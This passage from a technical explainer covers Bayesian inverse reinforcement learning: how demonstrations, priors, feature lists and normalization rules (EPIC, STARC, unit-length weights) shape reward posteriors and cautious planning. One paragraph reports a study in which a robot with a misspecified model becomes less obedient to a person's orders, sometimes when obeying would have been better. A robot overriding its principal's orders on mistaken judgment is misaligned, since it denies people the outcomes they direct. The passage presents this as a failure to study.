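Smoothness is a fair assumption for quantities such as closeness to an obstacle or roughness of terrain. It fails at boundaries such as the edge of a road, where moving a wheel slightly can change the consequences greatly. Levine and colleagues note that a standard kernel has trouble with rewards that are constant over wide regions and then jump. They offer a warped kernel that allows fast changes in chosen places, but the analyst still has to know that such jumps are plausible.

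## What does the posterior say about features missing from the demonstrations?

A smooth prior can supply reward estimates for places that appear in no demonstration. The demonstrations may also carry information about those places, depending on why the places are absent.

Many methods write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as minutes of travel or number of changes, and infer the weights. Let μ_j(s, a) be the expected discounted amount of feature j that follows if the demonstrator takes action a in state s and then acts optimally. The optimal Q-value is

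$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_j w_j\,\mu_j(s,a).$$

Because only Q-value differences within a state affect the Boltzmann likelihood, a weight drops out if every available action leads to the same amount of its feature. People may call a feature "missing" in at least five situations, and in two of them the demonstrations still constrain its weight:

| Situation | Commuter example | What the demonstrations show | Posterior for the weight |
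|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can reach the feature | A station on a closed line | Nothing | Same as the prior |
| The demonstrator could have reached it but avoided it | A connecting train the commuter never takes | A limit on how good it is | The prior, cut off above that limit |
| Every available action leads to the same amount of it | Coffee on the home platform | Nothing | Same as the prior |
| It always occurs together with another feature | Stairs at every change of trains | The sum of the two weights | The prior, restricted to that sum |
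| It occurs only in a new environment | A ferry that opens next year | Nothing | Same as the prior |

The posterior over a missing feature's weight is the same as the prior if the prior treats that weight as independent of everything the demonstrations identify. Otherwise, the demonstrations can change it indirectly, as they did with the value of the coffee.

### Avoiding a place is evidence about it

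The nine-tile gridworld of Bajgar and colleagues (2024) has the start in the top left corner, the goal in the top right, and an unsafe tile directly between them. The demonstrator never enters the unsafe tile. Going straight across takes two steps, and the detour through the middle row takes four.

An observer who knows the map can calculate how much discounted reward the demonstrator gave up by taking the detour. Suppose gamma is 0.9, and the observer knows that the goal has reward 10 and every other tile except the unsafe one has reward 0. If the unsafe tile has reward r, the direct route has a discounted return of 0.9r + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 + 0.9r. The detour has a return of 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.6. With beta at 3, a demonstrator choosing between these two routes would take the detour 1% of the time if r were 0 and 99.99% of the time if r were −5.

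Twelve detours in a row, about as many as fit into the 50 demonstrated steps, make any value of r above −2 very unlikely. But they are almost as likely if r is −5 as if it is −30, the true value, so below −2 the posterior follows the prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The posterior mean is about −10, and the probability that r is −30 or less is 0.3%.

In the actual experiment, the observer did not know the other rewards either. PolicyWalk and ValueWalk, the sampler that Bajgar and colleagues introduced, both use the map. They produced matching posteriors, which gave the unsafe tile the low reward described earlier.

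AVRIL, the variational method of Chan and van der Schaar, does not use the map, and it rated the unsafe tile no lower than most of the others. It connects rewards to Q-values only along the transitions in the demonstrations, so it can learn that stepping right from the start has a low Q-value but cannot attribute this to the tile on the right. A version that used the map corrected the error. Bajgar and colleagues note that ValueWalk would make the same error without a map, so the cause is the missing map rather than variational inference. AVRIL's posterior was also too narrow, for a separate reason.

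Chan and van der Schaar write that posterior uncertainty shows which areas we can say nothing about because we have seen no demonstrations there. The unsafe tile is a counterexample if we know the map. If we don't, another problem is that a neural network gives an answer for every state, including those its training didn't cover. The later variational method of Bajgar and colleagues (2026) trains its posterior only where it has data, so its output elsewhere is an extrapolation. They recommend adding states from other sources, such as trial runs of the learned policy.

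Avoidance is weaker evidence about tiles farther from the demonstrated route. A tile ten steps away could hold a sizable reward and still not be worth the trip, so the posterior there stays close to the prior. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) generated 100 random gridworlds of 64 tiles, with demonstrations that covered at most 25 of them. They scored policies on a scale where, under the true reward, random behavior earns 0 and the best policy earns 100. When they averaged scores over the posterior instead, the policy that is best under the true reward earned 64, compared with 112 for the policy that maximized the posterior mean. In the worst 10% of cases, the truly best policy earned −4 on average. That policy crosses tiles that the demonstrations did not cover, and the posterior gives many of these a substantial chance of being harmful.

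### Why would anyone head for the exit?

In the nine-tile gridworld, the demonstrator heads straight for the goal, but the posterior over the goal's reward includes both positive and mildly negative values. The episode ends at the goal, so the demonstrator may be seeking its reward or escaping penalties elsewhere.

To see how far this ambiguity extends, suppose every tile except the goal gives a reward of c per step and the goal gives g. From a tile next to the goal, leaving is worth c + 0.9g and wandering forever is worth 10c, so leaving is better whenever g is greater than 10c. If ordinary tiles give −1 per step, leaving is better for any goal reward above −10.

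The sampled posterior contains this dependence. The goal's reward is negative only in samples where other tiles have negative rewards too. A histogram of the goal's reward alone doesn't show this dependence, so a reader could wrongly conclude from the negative part that the demonstrator might dislike the goal more than the other tiles.

### When every action leads to the same result

A demonstrator can spend a long time in a state without revealing anything about its reward. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) built a gridworld with a "jail" that the agent cannot leave. All actions there have the same Q-value, so a Boltzmann demonstrator chooses each with equal probability, whatever the reward.

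This matters when an algorithm can choose where the next demonstration starts. A 2023 method by Kweon, Hwang and Park picks starting points where it expects the demonstrator's actions to be most random, on the assumption that unpredictable actions are informative. In the jail gridworld, it chose the jail every time and learned nothing useful about the three terrains with unknown rewards. Two other methods instead estimate how much a demonstration would reduce uncertainty about the reward or about the learned policy's mistakes. Both found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 test runs.

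### Features that always occur together

Suppose every change of trains involves a flight of stairs. Let w₁ be the commuter's dislike of the change itself and w₂ the dislike of the stairs. The earlier estimate of w = 2 is then an estimate of the sum w₁ + w₂. No number of trips can show how much each dislike contributes to the sum, so the prior determines the split.

With independent normal priors of equal width, the posterior is highest at (1, 1), the point on the line nearest the origin. A Laplace prior depends on |w₁| + |w₂|, which equals 2 everywhere between (2, 0) and (0, 2), so the posterior is flat along that stretch and falls off beyond it. Analysts often choose Laplace priors to get sparse answers, but here the prior density is the same whether one feature gets all the dislike or the two split it equally. An algorithm that returns the most probable reward could return any point on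 the stretch, depending on where its search began.

A prior that gives each weight some probability of being exactly zero does favor the ends. All three priors below give each weight a mean of 0 and a variance of 2:

| Prior on each weight | Most probable split | Standard deviation of w₁ | Probability that w₁ is negative | Probability that one weight is exactly zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | (1, 1) | 1.00 | 16% | 0 |
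| Laplace | Anywhere from (2, 0) to (0, 2) | 1.03 | 17% | 0 |
| Zero with probability 50%, otherwise normal | (2, 0) or (0, 2) | 1.15 | 7% | 69% |

If the station installs an elevator, w₁ becomes the whole penalty for changing trains. Under the first two priors, there is about a one in six chance that the commuter enjoys changing trains and disliked only the stairs.

The units also affect the answer. If the analyst counts each flight of stairs as two half-flights, the demonstrations identify w₁ + 2w₂ = 2. With the normal prior, the posterior now peaks at (0.4, 0.8), which attributes 80% of the penalty to the stairs. With the Laplace prior, it peaks at (0, 1), which attributes the whole penalty to the stairs.

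### Terrain that the designer never considered

The posterior for a feature that occurs only in a new environment is the same as the prior. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) used this to make a robot cautious about unfamiliar terrain.

Their evidence is a reward function that a designer wrote by hand, called the proxy, rather than a set of demonstrations. They assume that the designer tested the proxy in a particular environment and probably chose one that led to good behavior there. If w̃ is the proxy's weights and w the weights the designer really cares about,

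$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^\top \tilde{\varphi}\right),$$

where φ̃ is the expected total of each feature when a robot follows the proxy in the design environment. If that environment has no lava, the lava total is zero for every possible proxy. The lava weight therefore drops out of the likelihood, including its normalizing constant. A designer who left lava out of the reward might not care about it, or might simply not have thought of it.

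The method is closely related to learning from demonstrations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested two approximations. In one, they replaced the proxy with imaginary demonstrations of the behavior it produces, then ran ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

*Inverse Reward Design* tested the idea in Lavaland, a gridworld where a robot should reach a target quickly while avoiding grass and lava. The map used to design the proxy reward was 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, while the test map was 5% lava. A robot that followed the proxy could drive through the lava. The alternative robot sampled reward weights from the posterior and chose the path with the highest worst-case reward across the samples, and it entered lava less often.

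The posterior contained no evidence that lava is dangerous. If the prior for the lava weight is symmetric around zero, so is the posterior, and lava is as likely to be good as bad. The caution comes from planning for the worst sample, and its strength depends on arbitrary choices. For example, drawing more samples makes lava look worse without any new evidence. If the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the lowest of 100 sampled lava weights is about −2.5 on average, and the lowest of 1,000 is about −3.2.

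Comparing worst cases also requires a reference point. Adding a constant to every option's features does not change which option has the highest expected reward, but it can change which has the best worst-case reward. For example, if the analyst measures features relative to option B, then B scores zero under all weights, and the robot picks B unless A is better under every sample. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points and found that the typical feature totals from the design environment worked best, which makes an uncertain robot fall back on familiar behavior. They expect the best reference point to depend on the situation.

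A second version of Lavaland tested features that always occur together. The robot had two sensors, which agreed on every tile of the design map. On the test map, one sensor classified lava as grass and the other as the target. The cautious robot could not tell from the proxy which sensor mattered, so it went to a target on which both agreed.

Both versions gave the robot an indicator for each terrain. A harder version replaced these with 50 numbers per tile, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain, and no single number indicated lava. The designer's intended rewards were 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When the designer fitted a proxy directly to the 50 numbers, the cautious robot still avoided lava, because rewards that penalized lava fitted the design environment as well as the proxy did. The task became much harder when the designer first trained a classifier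 to label tiles as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier had no label for lava and sometimes labeled it as the target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid a new terrain that happened to be a giant pot of gold. They suggest having the robot ask the designer about unfamiliar features instead of always avoiding them.

### Exploration that no expert demonstrates

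An expert may leave out a behavior because the expert doesn't need it. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person picking fruit, who can feel whether it is ripe. A robot without a sense of touch would have to turn the fruit around and inspect it, which the person never demonstrates.

The simplest test has two doors. One hides gold worth 10 and the other a tiger worth −100. The expert knows where the gold is and always opens that door. The learner doesn't know, but it can listen for the tiger, which reduces its reward by 1. A learner that copies the expert's door choices without the expert's knowledge opens doors at random and earns about −45 on average. If listening always revealed the tiger, a learner that listened first would earn about 9.

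The expert could have listened but never did, so the demonstrations put an upper limit on the reward for listening. They cannot show how large the penalty for listening is, because an expert who already knows the answer would skip it even if there were no penalty. Vuorio and colleagues therefore set the reward for listening to a fraction k of the highest possible reward and put a separate prior on k.

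In the experiment, listening gave the right answer 85% of the time. The learner listened too little when the prior mean for k was low. As the mean rose, it listened longer and found the gold more often, but when the mean reached 1, listening was worth as much as the gold and the learner never opened a door. In a larger maze, a middle range of values led to about as much exploration as a hand-written reward.

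Only the mean of this prior affects what the learner does. The learner never observes a reward, so it cannot discover the true k while acting, and its expected total reward depends only on the mean of k. A narrow prior and a wide one with the same mean therefore produce identical behavior, although they represent different degrees of confidence.

The penalty for meeting the tiger also rests partly on an assumption. The expert's choices show that the tiger is worse than the gold, but not by how much. Vuorio and colleagues rescale the inferred rewards to run from −100 to 10. They call these bounds arbitrary, but the bounds affect the value of opening a door. After one signal that is 85% reliable, opening the indicated door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, ignoring discounting, so the learner should keep listening. If the lower bound were −20, the expected reward would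 be 5.5.

The method also assumes that the analyst knows in advance which states are safe to explore. Vuorio and colleagues leave the design of suitable priors to practitioners who know the problem.

### The prior and the feature list determine the caution

Later methods still need these inputs. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes very little about the space of true rewards except that the analyst has a prior over it. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to turn the posterior into a cautious policy, such as taking the worst case for each state or for the whole path, or comparing each state with reference features.

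These choices can reverse what a planner does with the same posterior. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020), a single demonstration crosses white cells and avoids red ones, which leaves the penalty for red uncertain. Three planners used the same 2,000 posterior samples. One maximized the average reward and took a shortcut through red. Another maximized its average reward in the worst 5% of samples. It also crossed a red cell, because white cells might be penalized too and the shortcut crossed fewer of them. The third measured its reward relative to the demonstrator's and avoided red, because the demonstrator had visited only white cells and crossing red risked doing worse if red was heavily penalized. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) recommends this comparison because it leads a planner to imitate the demonstrator where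 the reward weights are uncertain and to improve on the demonstrator where they are well known.

Sometimes the analyst builds caution into the prior. In the jail gridworld, the rewards for mud, water and lava each have a uniform prior from −100 to 0, while an ordinary tile has a reward of −1. Before any demonstration, the observer expects a reward of −50 for each terrain, so even a planner that ignores risk would take a long detour around them. This is reasonable if the analyst knows that the terrains are obstacles. But if the same prior were applied to a harmless new surface, the planner would avoid it just as strongly.

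A prior that is neutral in one environment can be biased in another, so neutral priors are not a general solution. Lazzati and Metelli proved this for priors they designed to remove a bias toward particular policies in a given environment. If a feature appears only after deployment, the analyst may not know which environment the prior should be neutral in.

The objection about the feature list is harder to answer, because a posterior can only represent uncertainty about features that the analyst included. Suppose the robot describes each tile with two numbers, and dirt is (1, 0), grass is (0, 1), and lava is (0.5, 0.5). Under every candidate reward, lava's value is then halfway between those of dirt and grass. If the design environment shows how the robot should trade off dirt and grass, the posterior has little uncertainty about how lava compares with both, so making the planner more cautious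 will not make the robot avoid lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a similar warning about encoding terrains by their colors.

A longer list of features can have the opposite effect. If lava triggers four features instead of one, and their weights have independent priors with standard deviation 1, the standard deviation of lava's total reward doubles from 1 to 2. A worst-case planner will then take a longer detour around lava only because the analyst described it in more detail.

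Leaving features out of the model is probably worse than including unnecessary ones. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) studies a robot that infers a person's preferences from orders and decides whether to follow them. With unnecessary features in its model, the robot was more obedient than it would have been with the correct model, and it still eventually gained as much as possible from using its own judgment. With features missing, it was less obedient, in some cases when obeying would have been better. The paper also proposes a test for missing features, based on how likely the robot is to follow the person's first order. The test only works if the missing features influenced the person's orders, so it can't detect that lava is missing from the model until someone has had a reason to give an order about it.

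## How do priors and normalization rules change the reported uncertainty?

Because the prior has so much influence, an analyst who knows little about a task would like a neutral one. No prior is neutral about everything, and the most obvious candidate does not produce a posterior. Many analysts also apply a normalization rule, a convention that picks one reward from each set of equivalent rewards. Such a rule can make a reward that nobody could infer look exactly known, or a clear preference look completely uncertain.

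### A flat prior has no posterior

The flat prior that Ramachandran and Amir allow sets P(R) = 1 for every possible reward. In the two-action example, the likelihood L depends on the difference d = r_A − r_B but not on the sum s = r_A + r_B. Changing variables from the two rewards to d and s gives the total that Bayes' rule has to divide by:

$$\iint L(r_A - r_B)\, dr_A\, dr_B = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} L(d)\, dd \;\times \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} ds = \infty.$$

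The integral over d is finite once the demonstrator has chosen each action at least once. The integral over s is the length of an infinite line, so their product is infinite and cannot be normalized to give a posterior. More demonstrations change only the integral over d.

A single unidentified direction, such as the constant shift that state-only rewards leave open, is enough to make the integral diverge.

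Replacing the infinite line with a very long one does not help much. Suppose each reward has a uniform prior between −M and M, and the demonstrator picks A 80% of the time in unlimited data. Then the difference d = r_A − r_B is 1.386 for any large enough M, but the standard deviation of r_A is 5.4 when M is 10 and 577 when M is 1,000. With the data fixed, the analyst's choice of M determines the width of the interval for r_A.

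### A uniform box favors some policies

A uniform prior on a box, with each reward between −1 and 1, gives a proper posterior. But Lazzati and Metelli show how this prior can favor some policies before any data arrive.

One of their examples has the same layout as the earlier two-state environment, where "go" leads permanently from s1 to s2. When gamma is close to 1, only the reward collected forever matters. Staying in s1 collects the reward for "stay", while going to s2 collects the larger of two rewards. Each of these three rewards is equally likely to be the largest, so "go" is the better action with probability 2/3. The two policies that stay in s1 therefore get a probability of 1/6 each, instead of the 1/4 they would get if all four policies were weighted equally. When gamma is 0.9, the probability that "go" is better is 65%.

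Any continuous prior that treats the three rewards alike, such as identical independent normal priors, also gives 2/3, so the result does not depend on the shape of the box. The result is not obviously a mistake, because a state with more options is better on average for someone whose preferences are unknown. In this environment, an analyst can be neutral about rewards or about policies, but not both.

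Lazzati and Metelli have a similar example for rewards that depend only on the state. There are two states, each with one action that stays and one that switches to the other state. Always switching is optimal only if both states have exactly the same reward, so this policy has probability zero under the box prior. The same is true under any other prior with a density, so the zero comes from assuming that rewards depend only on the state.

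The comparison for Boltzmann and soft-optimal demonstrators is how much of each feasible set lies inside the box. With one state, two actions and beta at 1, the feasible set is a line, and r_B can vary over a range of 2 if the demonstrator picks both actions equally often. The range falls to 1.31 if the demonstrator picks A one-third of the time and, by the same formula, to 0.61 if it picks A 80% of the time. The range is zero at 88%, so this box excludes any demonstrator that picks either action more often than that.

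Under the optimal model, the bias averages out if the transition probabilities are drawn uniformly at random, because the box then gives all deterministic policies the same average weight. Lazzati and Metelli show that this does not hold for the other two behavior models, and it is little help to an analyst who already knows the transition probabilities.

### Giving every policy equal weight

Lazzati and Metelli's alternative is a uniform prior over rewards whose optimal values and advantages stay within chosen bounds. This removes the bias by giving every policy's feasible set the same volume, provided the bound on advantages is wide enough to include the policy. Every reward that explains a policy has the form r₀ + Mv, where the policy determines r₀, the environment determines M, and v lists the value of each state. Bounding every v(s) between −C and C allows the same range of v for every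 policy, and M does not depend on the policy. The optimal model needs an extra factor that makes the bound on v depend on the policy.

The average reward in each feasible set then has a simple formula. The values of v are symmetric around zero, so they average out and leave r₀. After a convenient shift and rescaling, the averages are:

| Behavior model | Average reward for action a in state s |
|---|---|
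| Optimal | 1 if the demonstrator takes a there, 0 if not, and 1 divided by the number of actions if the demonstrator never visits s |
| Soft-optimal | log π(a given s) |
| Boltzmann | log π(a given s), minus the logarithm of the largest choice probability in s |

*The last two formulas apply when the demonstrator visits every state.*

A planner that maximizes expected reward needs only this average, which the analyst can estimate from demonstrations without a sampler or a map. But Lazzati and Metelli prove that, for a Boltzmann demonstrator who visits every state, planning with the average reward selects the demonstrator's favorite actions in any new environment, unless extra constraints forbid them. They also tested the method on a 10-by-10 grid where they reversed the movement actions, so that "left" moved right. The learner still tended to repeat the demonstrated actions.

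Fu and colleagues assumed state-only rewards to avoid the soft-optimal formula. Lazzati and Metelli defend the formula as the choice with the smallest average error when the analyst has no further assumptions to add. That is true under their prior, but the prior is itself a strong assumption about v.

The posterior is also very wide, which the average does not show. In the two-state example, take a Boltzmann demonstrator with beta at 1 and gamma at 0.9 who chooses "go" 52.5% of the time. The average reward is −0.1 for "stay" and zero for everything else. To make the new prior include the whole unit box, Lazzati and Metelli recommend a bound C of at least 10. With C = 10, the reward for "go" has a standard deviation of 7.8 even after unlimited demonstrations, compared with 0.58 under the unit-box prior before any demonstrations. If the two actions then swap destinations, "go" is better under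 the average reward, but the posterior probability that it is better is only 50.05%.

Lazzati and Metelli use this prior as a mathematical tool for choosing a policy and do not assume that demonstrators' rewards follow it. Credible intervals computed from the prior would mostly reflect C.

The prior gives actions equal chances of being best only in the environment the analyst designed it for. In one counterexample, s1 has two actions, s2 has one, and every action leads back to the state where it started. The prior gives both actions in s1 an equal chance of being best. That changes if one of them leads to s2 instead and gamma is close to 1. If rewards collected forever can be at most 1 per step in size and advantages at most 2, the same prior gives staying in s1 a 1/3 probability of being best. This probability falls toward 1/4 as the bound on advantages is loosened.

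### Rules that pick one reward

Many analysts remove the unidentified directions by convention instead of looking for a better prior. *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (Ortega, 2026) shows why absolute reward values require some convention. When an agent's policy update is exactly a Bayesian posterior, the update determines the relative rewards of different actions in the same situation, but not their level, which requires a baseline from outside the data.

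The simplest baseline is to fix one reward at zero. Economists often do this with an outside option, such as buying nothing. Fixing one action's reward in every state removes all potential shaping, because it gives one equation for each free number v(s). Other rules fix the scale. For example, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, require the vector of reward weights to have length 1. Their method, Bayesian REX, learns Atari games from ranked demonstrations and can draw 100,000 posterior samples in five minutes on a laptop.

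Two more elaborate normalization rules come from work on measuring the distance between rewards. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed EPIC, which removes shaping and scale before comparing rewards. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) also removes differences due to redistributing reward over next states.

| Rule | What it removes | Typical use |
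|---|---|---|
| One reward is zero | Constant shift | Choice models with an outside option |
| One action's reward is zero in every state | All potential shaping | Dynamic choice models in economics |
| Rewards average zero | Constant shift | Scores from paired comparisons |
| Weight vector has length 1 | Scale | Bayesian REX |
| Weights sum to one | Scale | Weights that express shares of importance |
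| Largest weight is one in absolute value | Scale | Plots that compare several rewards |
| EPIC | Shaping, constant shift and scale | Comparing rewards across environments |
| STARC | Shaping, redistribution, constant shift and scale | Comparing rewards in one known environment |

To see what the simpler rules do to a posterior, take the demonstrator who picks A 80% of the time in unlimited data. The observer has independent standard normal priors, fixes beta at 1, and applies each rule to finished posterior samples:

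| Rule | Reward of A | Reward of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 ± 0.707 | −0.693 ± 0.707 |
| Rewards sum to zero | 0.693, no spread | −0.693, no spread |
| B is zero | 1.386, no spread | 0 |
| Length 1 | 0.56 ± 0.44 | −0.56 ± 0.44 |
| Largest is one in absolute value | 0.61 ± 0.47 | −0.61 ± 0.47 |
| Sum to zero, then length 1 | 0.707, no spread | −0.707, no spread |
| Sum to one | 95% interval from −7.3 to 8.3 | 95% interval from −7.3 to 8.3 |

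*Entries with ± give the mean and standard deviation.*

All seven rows describe the same posterior. If B's reward is set to zero, the number reported for A is the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are required to sum to zero, it is half that difference. Either number can be reported, but a reader who mistook it for A's reward would think the demonstrations had determined that reward exactly.

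Requiring the rewards to sum to zero and the reward vector to have length 1 removes too much information for most purposes. Action A's reward would be 0.707 whether the demonstrator picked it 55% or 99% of the time, because the only information left is which action is better.

Making the rewards sum to one distorts the posterior the most. A has a higher reward than B in every original sample, but half of the samples have a negative sum. Dividing by a negative number reverses the order, so those samples rank B above A after normalization. The rule makes sense only if the analyst knows that all the weights are positive.

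### Dividing by a weight that may be zero

It is often useful to express one weight in units of another, for example a change of trains in minutes of travel, but this works badly if the data don't determine the weight in the denominator.

Suppose the commuter's penalty for a change is known to be 2, and the posterior for the penalty for ten minutes of travel is normal with mean 1. If the posterior's standard deviation is 0.1, there is a 95% probability that a change is as bad as 17 to 25 minutes of travel. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the 95% interval is 8 to 120 minutes, and about 2% of the samples give a negative time because in them the commuter enjoys traveling.

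When both weights have normal distributions centered on zero, their ratio follows a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, which has no mean. In principle, the ratio also has no mean when the denominator is normal but centered elsewhere, because the denominator's density at zero is still positive. The average of posterior samples of the ratio can jump whenever a sampled denominator is near zero, so medians and intervals are safer summaries.

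Dividing by the largest absolute weight avoids this, since that weight is zero only if all the weights are. But in half of the samples behind the table, A is then exactly 1, because A's reward happened to be larger in absolute value than B's. A plot would show a spike at 1, an artifact that has nothing to do with the demonstrator.

### Longer feature lists make weights look better known

Suppose the reward has d features, the weight vector has length 1, and the prior is uniform over directions. The squared weights sum to 1, so each squared weight has an expected value of 1/d, and each weight has a standard deviation of 1/√d. This standard deviation is 0.5 with 4 features, 0.1 with 100 and 0.05 with 400.

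A weight that the demonstrations give no information about keeps roughly this spread. In a model with 100 features, the value of the coffee might therefore be reported as 0 ± 0.1. The typical weight in that model is also about 0.1 in size, so the analyst has learned nothing about the coffee, even though the estimate looks precise. Printing the prior standard deviation next to the posterior one would make this clear.

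The prior over directions also depends on where the unit vectors came from. If the analyst draws weights from a uniform box and divides each vector by its length, the result favors the corners of the box, where all the weights are equally large, over the axes, where a single feature matters. The box extends a distance of √d from its center to a corner but only 1 along an axis. The probability collected from each direction grows as this distance to the power d, so the density at a corner exceeds the density at an axis by a factor of

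$$\left(\sqrt{d}\right)^d = d^{d/2}.$$

This factor is 2 for two features, 16 for four and 100,000 for ten. Independent Laplace priors favor the axes over the corners by the same factor, and independent normal priors favor neither.

These factors are ratios of densities, and in high dimensions each of these priors puts very little probability near the axes. The factors still matter when demonstrations are consistent with a wide range of directions, as they often are under the optimal model. Two analysts who both report "unit-length weights" may then disagree by a large factor about how plausible a sparse reward is.

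### EPIC and STARC

EPIC starts from m(x), the average reward for leaving a state x, where the analyst chooses the distributions from which to draw the action and the next state S′. It then replaces the reward with a canonical form,

$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\, m(s') - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[m(S)],$$

where S is a random state that EPIC normally draws from the same distribution as S′. If shaping lowers the rewards for leaving s, it lowers m(s) by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. The term for s′ cancels the other half of the shaping, and the last term removes a constant shift. EPIC then compares two canonical rewards by their correlation ρ, using the distance √((1 − ρ)/2), which ignores scale and runs from 0 to 1.

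The canonical reward depends on the distributions the analyst chooses. In the two-state example, where the original reward is 1 for "go" and 0 otherwise, the canonical reward for going to s2 is 0.28 if both actions are equally likely and 0.86 if the analyst draws "stay" in s1 90% of the time.

EPIC also counts transitions that never happen. The earlier shaped reward gives −2.6 for "go" wherever it leads, and differs from true potential shaping only on impossible transitions. No demonstration in this environment can distinguish it from the original reward, but the EPIC distance between the two is 0.998 if the analyst gives equal weight to all combinations of state, action and next state, including the impossible ones.

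Gleave and colleagues include impossible transitions because they may become possible after deployment. The two rewards do recommend opposite actions after the swap. However, *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that learned rewards can be inaccurate on these transitions, which lie outside their training distribution. If an analyst applies EPIC's canonical form to a reward posterior, the reported spread will partly reflect how the model extrapolates to impossible transitions.

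STARC uses the environment's transition probabilities instead. One version subtracts the value function of some fixed policy:

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\right].$$

It then divides the result by a norm, such as its length, to remove scale. With a uniformly random policy, the original and shaped rewards both become 0.091 for "go", −0.091 for "stay" and zero in s2, so the distance between them is zero. After the swap, the same formula and normalization make them exact opposites. A STARC distance therefore applies to one environment at a time.

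Other rules that remove shaping choose other members of the same class:

| Rule, before any division by a norm | "Go" | "Stay" | Each action in s2 | Best action after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stay" and one action in s2 are zero | 1 | 0 | 0 | "Go" |
| "Go" and one action in s2 are zero | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | "Go" |
| STARC with a random policy | 0.091 | −0.091 | 0 | "Go" |
| Smallest sum of squares | 0.007 | −0.071 | 0.032 | "Stay", narrowly |

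With unlimited demonstrations, each of these rewards has no spread and leads to a definite recommendation after the swap. The posterior under independent normal priors, with no normalization rule, was almost evenly split between the two actions.

The choice of norm also affects how well a distance between rewards tracks the loss from optimizing the wrong one. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues measured this correlation across 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states. Replacing EPIC's norms with ones based on the largest entry reduced its correlation from 0.778 to 0.052. The best-known STARC variant was less sensitive, with a correlation of 0.856 using squared entries and 0.873 using absolute values.

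Approximating a canonical form can increase the measured spread of a posterior. In a simulated robot arm task, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues estimated the distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it as 0.90, although the true distance is zero. They attribute the error to sampling noise, which accumulates because positive and negative errors don't cancel in their estimate. The rewards were still ranked correctly, with the negated reward farthest away at 1.71. But an analyst who computed distances between posterior samples this way could mistake the noise for uncertainty about the reward.

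*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out another residual from shaping, γE[Φ(S)] − γE[Φ(S′)], which remains in EPIC's canonical form when S and S′ have different distributions. Suppose the analyst samples the four state-action pairs of the two-state example equally often and uses the states reached as S′. Then S is s2 half of the time and S′ is s2 three-quarters of the time. With a potential of −4 at s2, the residual is 0.9. It is the same for every transition, so it doesn't affect EPIC's correlation, but a credible interval for any single canonical reward would include it.

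### Applying a rule before or after inference

So far, the normalization rules have mostly applied to samples already drawn, so they change the report but not the inference. Ramachandran and Amir's suggestion to rescale the rewards after computing their mean does the same. Building the rule into the prior, however, changes what the observer learns.

Suppose the demonstrator picks A eight times and B twice, with beta fixed at 1. Three analysts each give A a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1:

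| Treatment of B | Prior standard deviation of d | Posterior mean of d |
|---|---|---|
| Same prior as A; subtract r_B from both rewards afterward | 1.41 | 1.16 |
| r_B = 0 in the prior | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| r_B = −r_A in the prior | 2.00 | 1.33 |

The difference d is the identified part, and the analysts disagree about it because their rules gave it different priors. The disagreement disappears with unlimited data, or if the analysts adjust the prior on A so that d starts with the same distribution. For example, an analyst who fixes B at zero can make this adjustment by raising A's prior standard deviation from 1 to 1.41. More generally, a rule in the prior doesn't affect inference about the identified part if that part's prior stays the same.

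A unit-length rule with a fixed beta can cause errors that more data do not remove. If the rewards of A and B must lie on a circle of radius 1, they differ by at most √2, so with beta at 1 the model can give A a probability of at most 80.4%. If the demonstrator picks A 90% of the time, no allowed reward matches that rate. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on 0.707 for A and −0.707 for B, and its intervals keep narrowing even though it still predicts 80.4%.

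If the demonstrator picks A 80% of the time, the rule adds information about the sum of the rewards. The line where d = 1.386 crosses the circle at only two points, so the sum is either 0.28 or −0.28, which makes A's reward 0.83 or 0.55. The observer's standard deviation for A is then 0.14, compared with 0.44 when the rule is applied to finished samples.

Requiring the weight vector to have length 1 can also make the posterior exclude a weight of zero for the coffee, even though none of the commuter's choices depended on it. If the demonstrations determine every other weight, and those weights have a combined length of 0.6, the coffee's weight must be 0.8 or −0.8.

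Bayesian REX normalizes during inference, dividing each proposed weight vector by its length before evaluating it. In its likelihood for rankings, the log-odds of preferring one demonstration over another are β times the difference in total reward. If the feature totals of the two demonstrations differ by a vector of length ℓ, unit-length weights limit the log-odds to βℓ. This limit may rarely matter in long games, where totals can differ by far more than 1, but it could matter for short demonstrations or small features. If the observer also infers β, the limit disappears because β sets the scale.

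### When is a rule defensible?

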